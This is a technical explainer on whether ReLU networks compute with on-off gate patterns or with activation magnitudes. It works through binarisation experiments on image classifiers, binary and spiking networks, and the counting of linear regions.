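# Do activation on-off patterns or activation magnitudes carry a neural network's computation?

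## What it means for patterns or magnitudes to carry a computation

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The result is the unit's output, or activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer's outputs, such as a score for each class of image or a predicted price, fit the data.

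In one very common design, a unit outputs exactly zero when its weighted sum is negative. On any given input, some units are therefore off, and the rest are on with varying strengths. The pattern of which units are on is discrete, while the strengths are continuous. The same numbers carry both, so it takes an experiment to find out how much the computation depends on each, and results have differed widely. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, concluded from work on small image classifiers that almost everything such a network learns is in the on-off states. Other researchers have analyzed networks that store a quantity in how strongly a unit fires. The disagreement matters most to interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal parts, because the usual kind of explanation ("this unit responds to dogs") describes when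 a unit is on but not how strongly.

### ReLU units and gates

The weighted sum plus bias that a unit computes before its activation function is its pre-activation, $z$. The activation function described above is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Lakshminarayanan and Singh write it as a product,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z \cdot g(z), \qquad g(z) = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

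The factor $g$ is the gate, which passes the pre-activation unchanged when it is on and blocks it when it is off. The on-off pattern for an input is the ordered list of all the units' gates on that input. A unit's magnitude is the size of its output, considered separately from whether the unit is on or off. For an active ReLU unit, the magnitude is $z$.

There is a lopsidedness here that is easy to miss. Anyone who sees a ReLU network's outputs can recover the pattern by checking which of them are nonzero, but nobody can recover the outputs from the pattern. So a comparison of "pattern against magnitude" is really a comparison between the full activations and what remains of them once the strengths of the active units are gone. (Smooth activation functions have no region of exact zeros, and for those the sign of the output can take the gate's place.)

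### One affine map for each pattern

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. Write the gates of each hidden layer along the diagonal of a matrix, $D_1$ and $D_2$, with zeros everywhere else. Then the layers compute

$$h_1 = D_1(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = D_2(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad y = W_3 h_2 + b_3,$$

and substituting each line into the next gives

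$$y = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x \;+\; \left(W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3\right).$$

If the pattern stays fixed, so do $D_1$ and $D_2$, so everything in front of $x$ is one constant matrix and everything in the bracket is one constant vector. The network is then a single affine map, a linear map plus a constant. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, prove this for any number of layers. They also prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, called a linear region. Researchers have long counted linear regions to measure what a network can express.

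All of the nonlinearity is therefore in the gates. The on-off pattern selects which affine map applies, and the magnitudes determine where the input lies within that map's region. The output also depends on the magnitudes, and it may vary widely within a single region.

### A function of one input

Take a network with one input and two hidden units, $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and the output

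$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

For every $x$ between 0 and 1, unit $A$ is on and unit $B$ is off, so the pattern is (1, 0) and $f(x) = x$. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 share this pattern, but their outputs are 0.2 and 0.8. If the task is to tell whether $f$ is above 0.5, they belong to different classes. Within this range, the pattern doesn't help with the task, and only the magnitude of $A$ matters.

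(A pattern can also be finer than the task requires. Beyond $x = 1$ the function slopes back down, so that $f(1.2) = 0.8$ as well. The inputs 0.8 and 1.2 have the same output and different patterns.)

Adding a unit $C = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ with an outgoing weight of zero leaves $f$ unchanged. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the pattern of $A$, $B$ and $C$ is then (1, 0, 0) up to 0.5 and (1, 0, 1) above it, so the pattern determines the class. With nine such units, switching on at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the pattern would determine $f$ to within a tenth. It would never give the exact value, no matter how many units were added, because finitely many units have finitely many patterns, while $f$ takes every value between 0 and 1.

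Whether a pattern is sufficient depends on how many thresholds the network has and where they fall. Wide networks have a great many, and deep networks can also produce many with few units. *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) constructs a ReLU network that applies the same small block of units repeatedly, each time stretching one third of an interval to full length. After $k$ rounds, the pattern records $k$ digits of the input in base 3, except for inputs in the middle thirds, which the function flattens. Each round adds the same few units and makes the pattern three times as precise.

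### Gates depend on earlier magnitudes

The on-off pattern in one layer depends on the activation magnitudes in the layer before it, so patterns and magnitudes are not separate channels through the network. For example, whether a second-layer unit turns on depends on a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, and their magnitudes affect that sum.

*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives a very small example. A network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ has two first-layer units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and one second-layer unit whose pre-activation is their sum minus 1. At the input (0.3, 0), both first-layer units output 0.3, so their sum is below 1 and the second-layer unit is off. At (0.6, 0), both output 0.6 and the second-layer unit is on. The first-layer pattern is (1, 1) in both cases, so the second-layer unit switches on because of the change in first-layer magnitudes.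 When both first-layer units are off, their sum is zero and the second-layer unit cannot be on, so only seven of the eight conceivable on-off patterns ever occur.

Sudjianto and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, with two units in the first layer and four in the second. They choose weights so that, when only one first-layer unit is on, the second-layer units switch on one after another as its output $h$ passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The second layer's on-off pattern therefore shows which range $h$ falls in.

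Magnitudes in earlier layers set the gates in later ones, which makes almost any experiment on the subject harder to interpret. Even if the pattern in the last hidden layer determines the class, the earlier magnitudes may have been indispensable in producing that pattern. An experimenter who scrambles the magnitudes must also decide whether to let the downstream gates respond. If they do, the scrambling damages the pattern as well. To avoid this, *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the signs of all units on an undisturbed run and enforced them at every layer while replacing the magnitudes. This isolates the magnitudes, but it tests only whether they matter for anything beyond setting later gates.

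### The scale of a unit is a convention

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiply all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by $c$, and its pre-activation becomes $cz$. That has the same sign as $z$, so the gate is the same on every input, while the output is $c$ times as large. Now divide the unit's outgoing weights by $c$. A unit in the next layer that used to receive $w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ receives

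$$\frac{w}{c} \cdot c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

and nothing after that point changes. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) has the proof line by line. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the rescaling to every hidden unit at once, with a different $c$ for each, and so obtains an infinite family of weight settings that all compute the same function.

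This rescaling changes a unit's absolute magnitude but not its gate. If one unit outputs 50 and another outputs 0.5, we can't tell which matters more without looking at their outgoing weights. Magnitudes still aren't arbitrary, because the factor $c$ is the same for all inputs, so rescaling preserves the ratio between a unit's outputs on two different inputs. In the example above, unit $A$ is four times as active at 0.8 as at 0.2 whatever the value of $c$, and the class depends on that difference.

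The symmetry can also distort the results of experiments that binarise a network, which means replacing each graded activation with one of two fixed values. The value is zero for units that are off, but the experimenter has to choose the value for units that are on. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, gave all active units in a layer the same constant. Two networks that compute identical functions can then score differently after the replacement, because a unit with outgoing weights of $w/c$ contributes $c$ times less than its counterpart with outgoing weights of $w$. Giving each unit its own average activation avoids the problem, since the average scales by the same factor $c$ as its activations. A poor score under a single constant is therefore weak evidence against patterns, because some of the loss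 may come from the choice of constant.

### Choosing a class and computing a value

A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so errors in the outputs don't affect its answer as long as the same class still has the largest one. In a regression network, the output is itself the predicted number, so any error in it is an error in the answer. Both networks can have the same kind of hidden layers.

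Göring and colleagues give a formula for how much error a classifier can tolerate. They split each class score into two parts. The first depends only on the signs of the last hidden layer, with each unit's magnitude set to its average for that sign. The second, the remainder, holds the deviations from those averages. The full network and its sign-only version can choose different classes only where the remainder is at least as large as the sign-only lead of one class over another. In the one-input example, an error of 0.2 in $f$ is equally large for regression at $x = 0.8$ and $x = 0.51$, but it leaves the class unchanged at $x = 0.8$ and can easily change it at $x = 0.51$.

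Image classification, where most of the evidence for patterns comes from, is thus the more favorable setting for them. Göring and colleagues worked only with classifiers of small images and leave regression and language models to future work. A language model falls somewhere between classification and regression, because it picks a next word from a list but its training also rewards it for getting the probabilities right.

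### Decoding, intervention and training tests

Experiments on this question fall into three kinds, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing results of different kinds.

A **decoding test** trains or builds a new reader, often a simple classifier called a probe, on part of the activations and measures what it can recover. If a probe given only the on-off pattern recovers the class, the pattern contains that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, stress that this shows little about the network itself, because later layers may never use what the probe found. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from partial information. One safeguard they describe is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. If a probe fails, the information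 may be missing, or the probe may be too weak to extract it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) states that a high score shows "that information is available, not how much it shapes the representation."

In the one-input example, a reader can always tell the class from the pattern of $A$, $B$ and $C$ because it includes $C$. But $C$ has an outgoing weight of zero, so the network doesn't use it.

In real networks too, the information a probe can read from activations can differ from what affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small squares, to count objects in simple pictures. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the squares containing objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did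 not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same squares, but copying in the activations of a single object could change the answer from one to two.

That copying is an **intervention test**, an experiment that alters some of the activations inside a trained network and measures the change in its output. Only this kind of test gives direct evidence of what the network uses. In the one-input example, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives the opposite result to the decoding test. When each active unit's output is replaced by its average when on, $A$ gives 0.5 for every input, $B$ is off, and $C$ contributes nothing, so the output is always 0.5. The output therefore no longer indicates the class, and the network is right half the time.

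Interventions also have weaknesses. The later layers of a network trained on graded values may perform badly after binarising only because the input is unfamiliar. Jung and colleagues, who binarised one layer at a time without retraining, therefore call the remaining accuracy a lower bound on the information in the pattern. An unchanged output is not conclusive either. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. An intervention that does change the output shows that some activations matter, but not what they represent. Huang and Chang's middle-layer activations moved the count towards that of the other picture, but often failed to bring it to the right total when there were three or four objects.

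A **training test** trains a network under a restriction and measures what it can still learn. Lakshminarayanan and Singh fixed the gates in advance and let training change only the weights. Another option is to train a network whose units output only 0 or 1. One such unit with its threshold at 0.5 can compute the class "$f$ above 0.5" exactly, and $k$ evenly spaced units can approximate the value of $f$ with a staircase that is never off by more than $1/(2(k+1))$. This shows that binary units can do the task, but the original network still computes both the class and the value with one graded unit. Success in a training test therefore shows that a network trained without magnitudes doesn't need them, and leaves open whether an ordinary network uses them. Failure may result from the training method, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent,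 the standard way of adjusting weights, gets no signal from it without a workaround.

Decoding tests are still useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using them to generate hypotheses and then using interventions to confirm those hypotheses, which seems about right for on-off patterns as well.

### What it takes to explain a unit

Suppose a unit is on for pictures of dogs and off for everything else, but outputs 0.4 on one dog and 6 on another. The next layer receives those numbers, so a full explanation of the unit must either account for the strength of its output or show that the strength does not matter.

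The second option can be tested by experiment. "On for dogs" implies that all dog pictures have the same effect on this unit, so one can swap the unit's output between dog pictures and see whether the network's behaviour changes. (Causal scrubbing is a systematic form of this idea.) If the behaviour stays the same, the strength of the output doesn't matter for that behaviour, though it might matter for another. For example, a swap might leave the predicted class unchanged but shift the network's confidence in it. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete. The strength might track the dog's size, how clearly it is visible, or how many dogs there are, and "on for dogs" doesn't distinguish between these. Barez and colleagues ask for something similar for whole mechanisms, which they call completeness, the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for. They report that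 a circuit, a set of connected parts identified as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variance. The unexplained part could include a fair amount of graded computation.

Many researchers now explain directions in a layer's activations rather than single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list $s = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and a decoder that rebuilds $a$ by using the entries of $s$ as weights on the columns of a matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training pushes most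 entries of $s$ to zero on any one input. Each entry is called a latent, and its column is the latent's direction. Researchers hope that each latent captures a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Like a ReLU unit, a latent is on or off and has a strength when on, so the same standard applies to it. Latents also have the problem of scale, because a column can grow by any factor if its latent shrinks to match, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Barez and colleagues explain that designers usually prevent this by holding every column at length one, since training could otherwise reduce a penalty on large latents by shrinking them all and lengthening the columns, with no gain in sparsity. With the columns fixed, a latent's strength is the distance it moves the reconstruction along its direction, and the strengths of two latents in the same SAE are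 on one scale.

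## Image classifiers with activations replaced by ones and zeros

The most direct way to see what a classifier loses without its activation magnitudes is to replace each activation with 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) did this to AlexNet in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. AlexNet's results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, began the move to neural networks in image recognition. The network has five convolutional layers, in which each filter (a small set of weights) detects the same pattern at every position in the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the layer before.

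They ran photographs from another collection, which has 20 classes of object, through the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output, once with the original numbers and once with every positive number set to 1. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images containing an object above images without it, with 100 for a perfect ranking.

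| Layer | Full activations | Ones and zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 3.5 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 4.8 |
| fc-6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 0.2 |
| fc-7 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 0.4 |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that magnitude is "largely unimportant". That is a fair summary for the two fully connected layers, where scores fell by about the size of the error bars, but less so for conv-1, where the score fell by almost a third.

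One likely reason is that conv-1 outputs are nonzero 87.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% in conv-2 and 27.7% in conv-5. Because a bit that is almost always 1 carries little information, a conv-1 unit's on-off state can carry at most 0.54 bits on average, compared with 0.99 for a conv-2 unit. The conv-1 outputs come after max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, so a 1 means only that at least one of the neighbours was on. Some of the loss may therefore come from setting the threshold at zero, and a higher threshold might have kept more information.

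The same team also tested object detection, where the system has to find objects as well as name them. Binarising conv-5 lowered the score from 47.6 to 45.7. Reducing each filter's grid of outputs to its largest value, which keeps the strength but discards the positions, lowered it to 25.4. So for detection, where a filter fires matters much more than how strongly it fires. But the detector works by classifying candidate boxes that a separate program proposes, so even here the features only had to support a choice between classes.

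### Binarising one layer of a trained network

All of those scores come from new classifiers, so they are decoding results. Blot, Robert and colleagues (*SHADE*, 2018) kept more of the original network. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the ReLU in one layer with a function that outputs $m$, the unit's average positive value, when the pre-activation is at least $m$, and zero otherwise. They then retrained the layers above. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

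| Network | Original | Late layer binary | Middle layer binary | First layer binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.68 | 64.92 | 62.45 | 61.13 |
| AlexNet-like | 83.25 | 82.71 | 82.38 | 82.01 |
| Inception | 91.34 | 91.41 | 90.88 | 90.21 |
| ResNet | 93.24 | 92.67 | 92.09 | 91.99 |

The losses are small everywhere and larger in layers closer to the input. But the threshold is $m$, not zero, so the bit counts weakly active units as off and carries information about magnitude that the on-off pattern lacks. The experiment shows that one bit per unit, with a well-chosen threshold, is nearly enough for the retrained layers, but it doesn't show that the on-off pattern would be.

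Jung and colleagues (experiments run in 2020, posted in 2024) fed the true on-off pattern, scaled by a constant, to the frozen network. In a network with five convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they binarised the last convolutional layer but dropped when they binarised a middle one. Accuracy varied across layers in the same way in a similar network trained on handwritten digits. In both networks, accuracy was lowest in the layer with the largest share of units on, which fits the explanation above for conv-1. In VGG16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, accuracy went up and down from layer to layer, but the last layer's on-off pattern again kept much of the information.

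(Their formula leaves it unclear whether they computed the constant separately for each image. If they did, it would smuggle one graded number per image back in, namely how active the layer is overall.)

They also tried the on-off pattern in class activation maps, which add up the last convolutional layer's outputs to show which parts of an image support a class. They tiled four photographs into one picture and checked whether the map for a given class pointed to the right tile. With VGG16, it pointed to the right tile 97.0% of the time using full activations and 97.4% using ones and zeros. Full activations did somewhat better in a second test, which blanked out pixels in order of their importance on the map and tracked the fall in accuracy.

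### How retraining changes the result

*Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (Wu, Lin and Tang, 2015) applied several of these treatments to the last hidden layer, so we can see how much the results depend on retraining. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Last hidden layer | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded activations | 99.11 | 75.40 | 56.66 |
| Binarised, nothing retrained | 95.38 | 38.04 | 53.67 |
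| Binarised, final classifier retrained | 98.37 | 62.39 | 54.06 |
| Whole network trained to give binary outputs | 99.22 | 75.76 | 56.13 |

On CIFAR-10, binarising the last hidden layer lowers accuracy by 37 points, 13 points or not at all, depending on which parts of the network can adapt. Some of the 37-point drop may occur only because the classifier wasn't trained on binary input, especially as Wu and colleagues don't mention rescaling it. Retraining lets the classifier's weights adjust to the new scale, so scale can't explain the 13-point drop. In this network, the layer's activation magnitudes held information about the class that a linear classifier couldn't get from the on-off pattern, so the last layer's pattern isn't always enough.

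The bottom row describes a different network, whose units learned new responses that suit a binary code. On ImageNet they were active 42% of the time, whereas Wu and colleagues describe ordinary AlexNet features as quite sparse. The more of a network one retrains, the more the result reflects what binary units can do rather than what the original network was doing. Blot and colleagues' first-layer results mostly reflect what binary units can do, because every layer above the first could adapt.

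### Training with binary activations from the start

The standard way to get a training signal through a step function is the straight-through estimator, which *SURGE* (2026) sets out before proposing an improvement. Most binary networks use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so each unit outputs $b = \mathrm{sign}(z)$. This makes no difference to what a unit can express, since $b = 2g - 1$ and the next layer can absorb the change by adjusting its weights and bias. The network computes with the true sign on the way forward. On the way back, training pretends that the sign function had a slope of one near zero:

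$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} \quad \text{if } |z| \le 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $L$ is the training error. Suppose $z = 0.3$, so that $b = +1$, and the error would be smaller if $b$ were lower. The true gradient with respect to $z$ is zero. The estimator instead passes the signal through, and training nudges $z$ down until it crosses zero and $b$ flips to −1. At $z = 4$ the estimator passes nothing.

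The same trick works for binary weights. Training stores a real-valued copy of each weight, uses only its sign in the forward pass, and applies the updates to that copy.

Wu and colleagues instead start with a ramp activation, $\min(\max(kz + 0.5,\, 0),\, 1)$, and reward a larger slope $k$ during training, so the ramp gradually steepens toward a step. At the end they replace it with a true step function.

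The first networks with binary weights and activations throughout their hidden layers, called BNN, appeared in 2016. *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022) compares BNN and its successors on ImageNet. The rows below are binary versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network.

| Network | Year | Main addition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
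| BNN | 2016 | | 42.2 |
| XNOR-Net | 2016 | Scaling factors | 51.2 |
| Bi-Real Net | 2018 | Real-valued shortcuts | 56.4 |
| ReActNet | 2020 | Learned thresholds and reshaped outputs | 65.9 |
| BNext-18 | 2022 | Scaling computed from the layer's input and output | 68.4 |
| ResNet-18, full precision | | | 69.6 |

Guo and colleagues designed BNext themselves, and its largest version reaches 80.6% accuracy. The 2026 method in *SURGE* reached 66.7% on ResNet-18, so BNext-18 still has the smaller gap.

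### Repairs that bring graded values back

Several of the additions in the table put magnitudes back, which weakens the 1.2-point gap as evidence that a network can do without them.

XNOR-Net's scaling factors are the mildest case of keeping magnitude information. The network replaces an input vector $x$ with $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, where $\alpha$ is a single positive number. $\alpha$ carries no information about the image unless the network computes it separately for each input, in which case it adds one graded number to the signs.

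A real-valued shortcut restores far more. It adds the values from before the sign function to the output of the binary layer. Suppose a unit's value is 0.3 on one image and 2.0 on another. Both have sign +1, so the binary layer receives the same input from this unit each time. Suppose the layer also outputs −1 at that unit's position on both images. With the shortcut, the sums are −0.7 and 1.0, which the next sign function turns into −1 and +1, so the difference in magnitude changes the bit the next layer receives. Multiplications inside the binary layers still use only signs, but the shortcuts carry graded values from layer to layer.

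ReActNet learns a threshold for each channel (the set of units sharing a filter), which still leaves the output at one bit. It also applies a learned, graded function to the output of each binary layer, and the version in the table includes Bi-Real Net's shortcuts. BNext keeps the shortcuts, multiplies each layer's output by factors computed from the layer's graded input and output, and adds a second path that multiplies the output element by element. These graded parts can be coarse. BNext-18 still reached 67.3% with 4-bit numbers in the scaling branches and 8-bit numbers in the first and last layers.

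Later work also keeps some parts of the network above one bit. *BHViT* (2025) reports that binary networks do well on ImageNet when they leave the layers that shrink the image at full precision. In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) binarised a type of convolution that earlier attempts had struggled to binarise, using a 1.58-bit convolution (three possible values instead of two) and an extra shortcut.

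Other gains came from better training, which added no graded values to the finished network. A small BNext model scored 65.0% with ordinary training and 70.8% when it also learned to match the outputs of a full-precision teacher network. SURGE attaches a full-precision branch to each binary layer and subtracts the branch's output, so the branch improves the gradients without affecting the result. This raised one CIFAR-10 network from 87.4% to 88.0%, and the branch can be removed after training. Some of the early gap must therefore have come from the difficulty of training binary units rather than the lack of magnitudes.

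In *Beyond a Single Sign*, Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026) tested the value of magnitude more directly by giving each unit a second threshold. The next layer then receives two bits per unit, which distinguish low, middle and high pre-activations. This works like the extra units in the one-input example, which switched on at evenly spaced points. In a binary vision transformer, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.8% to 44.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the best version scored 0.06 points higher, but a difference that small in a single run is not evidence of a gain.

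The transformer experiment is flawed as evidence on this question because the modified layers also pass on a real-valued copy of each pre-activation, clipped to between −1 and 1, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test the new layer structure with a single repeated sign. Their results with VGG-16, a convolutional network, are easier to interpret. At about 4.6 million parameters, a network with four thresholds per unit reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.9% for a conventional binary network. At that size, using fewer units and recording more about how strongly each one responded gave higher accuracy.

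### Binary weights and binary activations

Every binary network in the ImageNet table has binary weights as well as binary activations, so the table can't show how much accuracy is lost to binary activations alone. Wu and colleagues separated the two on CIFAR-10. Their network scored 75.4% with graded activations and weights, 73.1% with binary activations in all layers and graded weights, and 63.6% when most of the weights were binary too. They binarised the weights crudely, by taking the signs of trained weights and retraining only the biases and slopes, so a better method would have lost less accuracy. Even so, binary weights probably account for much of the early binary networks' low scores.

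In many language models described as "one-bit", only the weights have low precision. BitNet b1.58 has weights of −1, 0 or 1, but its activations have 8 bits, or up to 256 levels. The networks in *1 bit is all we need* (2025) have single-bit parameters, which does not determine how precise their activations are.

Activations in language models seem harder to compress than weights. *BWLA* (2026) compresses weights to nearly one bit without end-to-end retraining, but targets only "low-bit" activations because a few activations are extremely large. A single constant for all active units would have to represent both these outliers and the ordinary values, so the averages that work well in an image classifier may not work at all in a language model.

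### Transformers and spiking language models

Recent vision transformers lose more accuracy when made binary than the best convolutional networks do. *High-Fidelity Differential-information Driven Binary Vision Transformer* (2025) reports 60.7% accuracy on ImageNet for a binary version of DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, compared with 79.9% at full precision. The best previous binary version reached 55.7%.

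Binarising only one part of a network can leave its performance intact. In a transformer's attention, each position in the image or text compares its query vector with the key vectors of other positions to determine how much information to take from each. *BinaryAttention* (2026) keeps only the signs of queries and keys, and after retraining it matches or exceeds full-precision attention on image tasks. This is plausible because the signs of two vectors with many entries preserve much of the angle between them. A separate set of vectors carries the information that each position takes, and the method doesn't reduce these to signs.

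BERT is a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. A binary version made with the SURGE method averages 72.0 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.9 for full-precision BERT and 41.0 for an earlier binary version.

Units in spiking language models emit only identical pulses, but the pulses usually encode graded numbers. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026), each unit fires at most once within a time window, and the time between the spike and a fixed reference point serves as the activation. The design matched ordinary models on understanding tasks but not at predicting text. *QuantaSpike* (2026) spreads each activation over four time steps. The spiking models in *Matterhorn* (2026) exactly reproduce a network with 4-bit activations. All of these models use magnitudes, so their successes are not evidence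 that a language model could work without them. The near-baseline scores in *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) are not evidence of this either.

*Matterhorn* includes a small test of magnitude. Its encoding can treat values near zero as silence, which saves energy. In a model with 7 billion parameters, widening this silent zone by one step raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 5.74 to 6.10, and widening it by two steps raised it to 13.25. Without retraining, even differences among fairly weak activations affect this model's predictions.

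*SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes the closest thing to a language model with on-off units. Each block has a hidden layer whose units output exactly 0 or 1, but attention stays continuous, and so does the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block reads and updates. Liu trained the model from scratch alongside a GPT-2 model of similar size. Liu's model reached a perplexity of 8.90, compared with 8.27 for the GPT-2 model. The binary units may not account for the whole difference, because the two designs differ in other ways. However, the continuous stream can carry graded values past the binary units, as the shortcuts do in Bi-Real Net.

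### From small losses to unused magnitudes

It is tempting to go from "accuracy barely fell" to "the network doesn't use its magnitudes". There are a few problems with this.

Binarising a single late layer gives the best results, but graded values in all the earlier layers still determine which of its units are on. When Wu and colleagues binarised every layer of a trained AlexNet at once, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 55.1% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 75.4% to 18.2%. These drops exaggerate the importance of magnitudes because errors accumulate from layer to layer. When they binarised the CIFAR-10 network one layer at a time, retraining the layers above after each step, accuracy recovered to 45.5%, still about 30 points below the original. A network trained with binary units from the start did far better, so the ordinary network relies on magnitudes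 much more than the task requires.

Redundancy can also hide the use of magnitudes. Suppose $n$ active units all count in favour of a class, each with weight $w$, and their strengths have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Together they add about $wn\mu$ to the class score. Replacing each strength by the mean introduces an error, but if the deviations are independent they mostly cancel, and the typical error is only $w\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Relative to the total, that is

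$$\frac{w\sigma\sqrt{n}}{wn\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}.$$

The last hidden layer of AlexNet has 4,096 units, and about a fifth of them are on for a given image. Even if the standard deviation of their strengths equals the mean ($\sigma = \mu$), replacing activations with ones and zeros causes an error of only around 3%. In a layer with ten active units, the error would be about 32%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real deviations are not fully independent and real weights differ in size and sign. The original network still adds up graded strengths, but the figures show how a wide layer could lose almost nothing from the replacement even if every unit's strength affects the score.

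Extra width can also make up for missing magnitudes during training. When Wu and colleagues doubled the number of channels in every layer, the accuracy of their fully binary CIFAR-10 network rose from 73.1% to 76.2%, above the original graded network's 75.4%. On ImageNet, doubling raised the binary network's accuracy from 43.3% to 49.5%, still below the graded network's 55.1%. Several binary units therefore seem able to replace one graded unit, so a network with enough spare units can do without graded activations.

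Class labels are coarse, and there is mixed evidence for the expectation that tasks with finer distinctions need magnitudes more. IR-Net, a 2020 binary version of ResNet-18, falls short of full precision by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet, so the gap grows with the number of classes. However, the full-precision network also makes more errors on the harder datasets. Relative to those errors, the binary network makes 63%, 29% and 38% more, which shows no consistent trend. ReActNet loses 3.7 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The binary DeiT-Small beats its full-precision counterpart on CIFAR-100, by 72.3% to 72.0%, but loses by 19 points on ImageNet. It had a teacher network, however, and without one it scored 68.7% on CIFAR-100. These datasets differ in size and difficulty as well as in the number of classes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coarse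 labels.

Tasks with graded answers would be a better test, but there are only a few results. In object detection, where the system predicts the coordinates of boxes, SURGE scored 77.0 and the full-precision version 78.8. In the BERT comparison, the binary model scored 71.7 and the full-precision model 90.1 on rating how similar two sentences are, a much larger loss than on judging whether a film review is positive (88.6 against 93.2). That fits the idea that graded answers need graded activations. However, the largest loss, from 59.7 to 24.1, was on the yes-or-no question of whether a sentence is grammatical, so a coarse label does not guarantee that the network can compute it without magnitudes. The scoring differs between tasks, so the sizes of the losses are only roughly comparable.

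## Linear regions and what a pattern retains about the input

A binarised layer can pass on only what its on-off pattern retains about the input. The number of patterns a network can produce limits how much a pattern can retain, but which inputs get similar patterns matters more.

### The ceiling on the number of patterns

In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit's pre-activation is zero along a straight line. The unit is active on one side of the line and inactive on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space it divides. These boundaries divide the input space into linear regions.

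Since $N$ units have $2^N$ conceivable patterns, no ReLU network with $N$ units can have more than $2^N$ regions, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note. With few inputs, the real limit is far lower. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so one of the eight patterns never occurs. With one input, each first-layer unit has a single threshold, so $N$ units have at most $N+1$ patterns. In general, one layer of $N$ units with $d$ inputs has at most

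$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{N}{j}$$

patterns. For ten units and two inputs, that is $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$, compared with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

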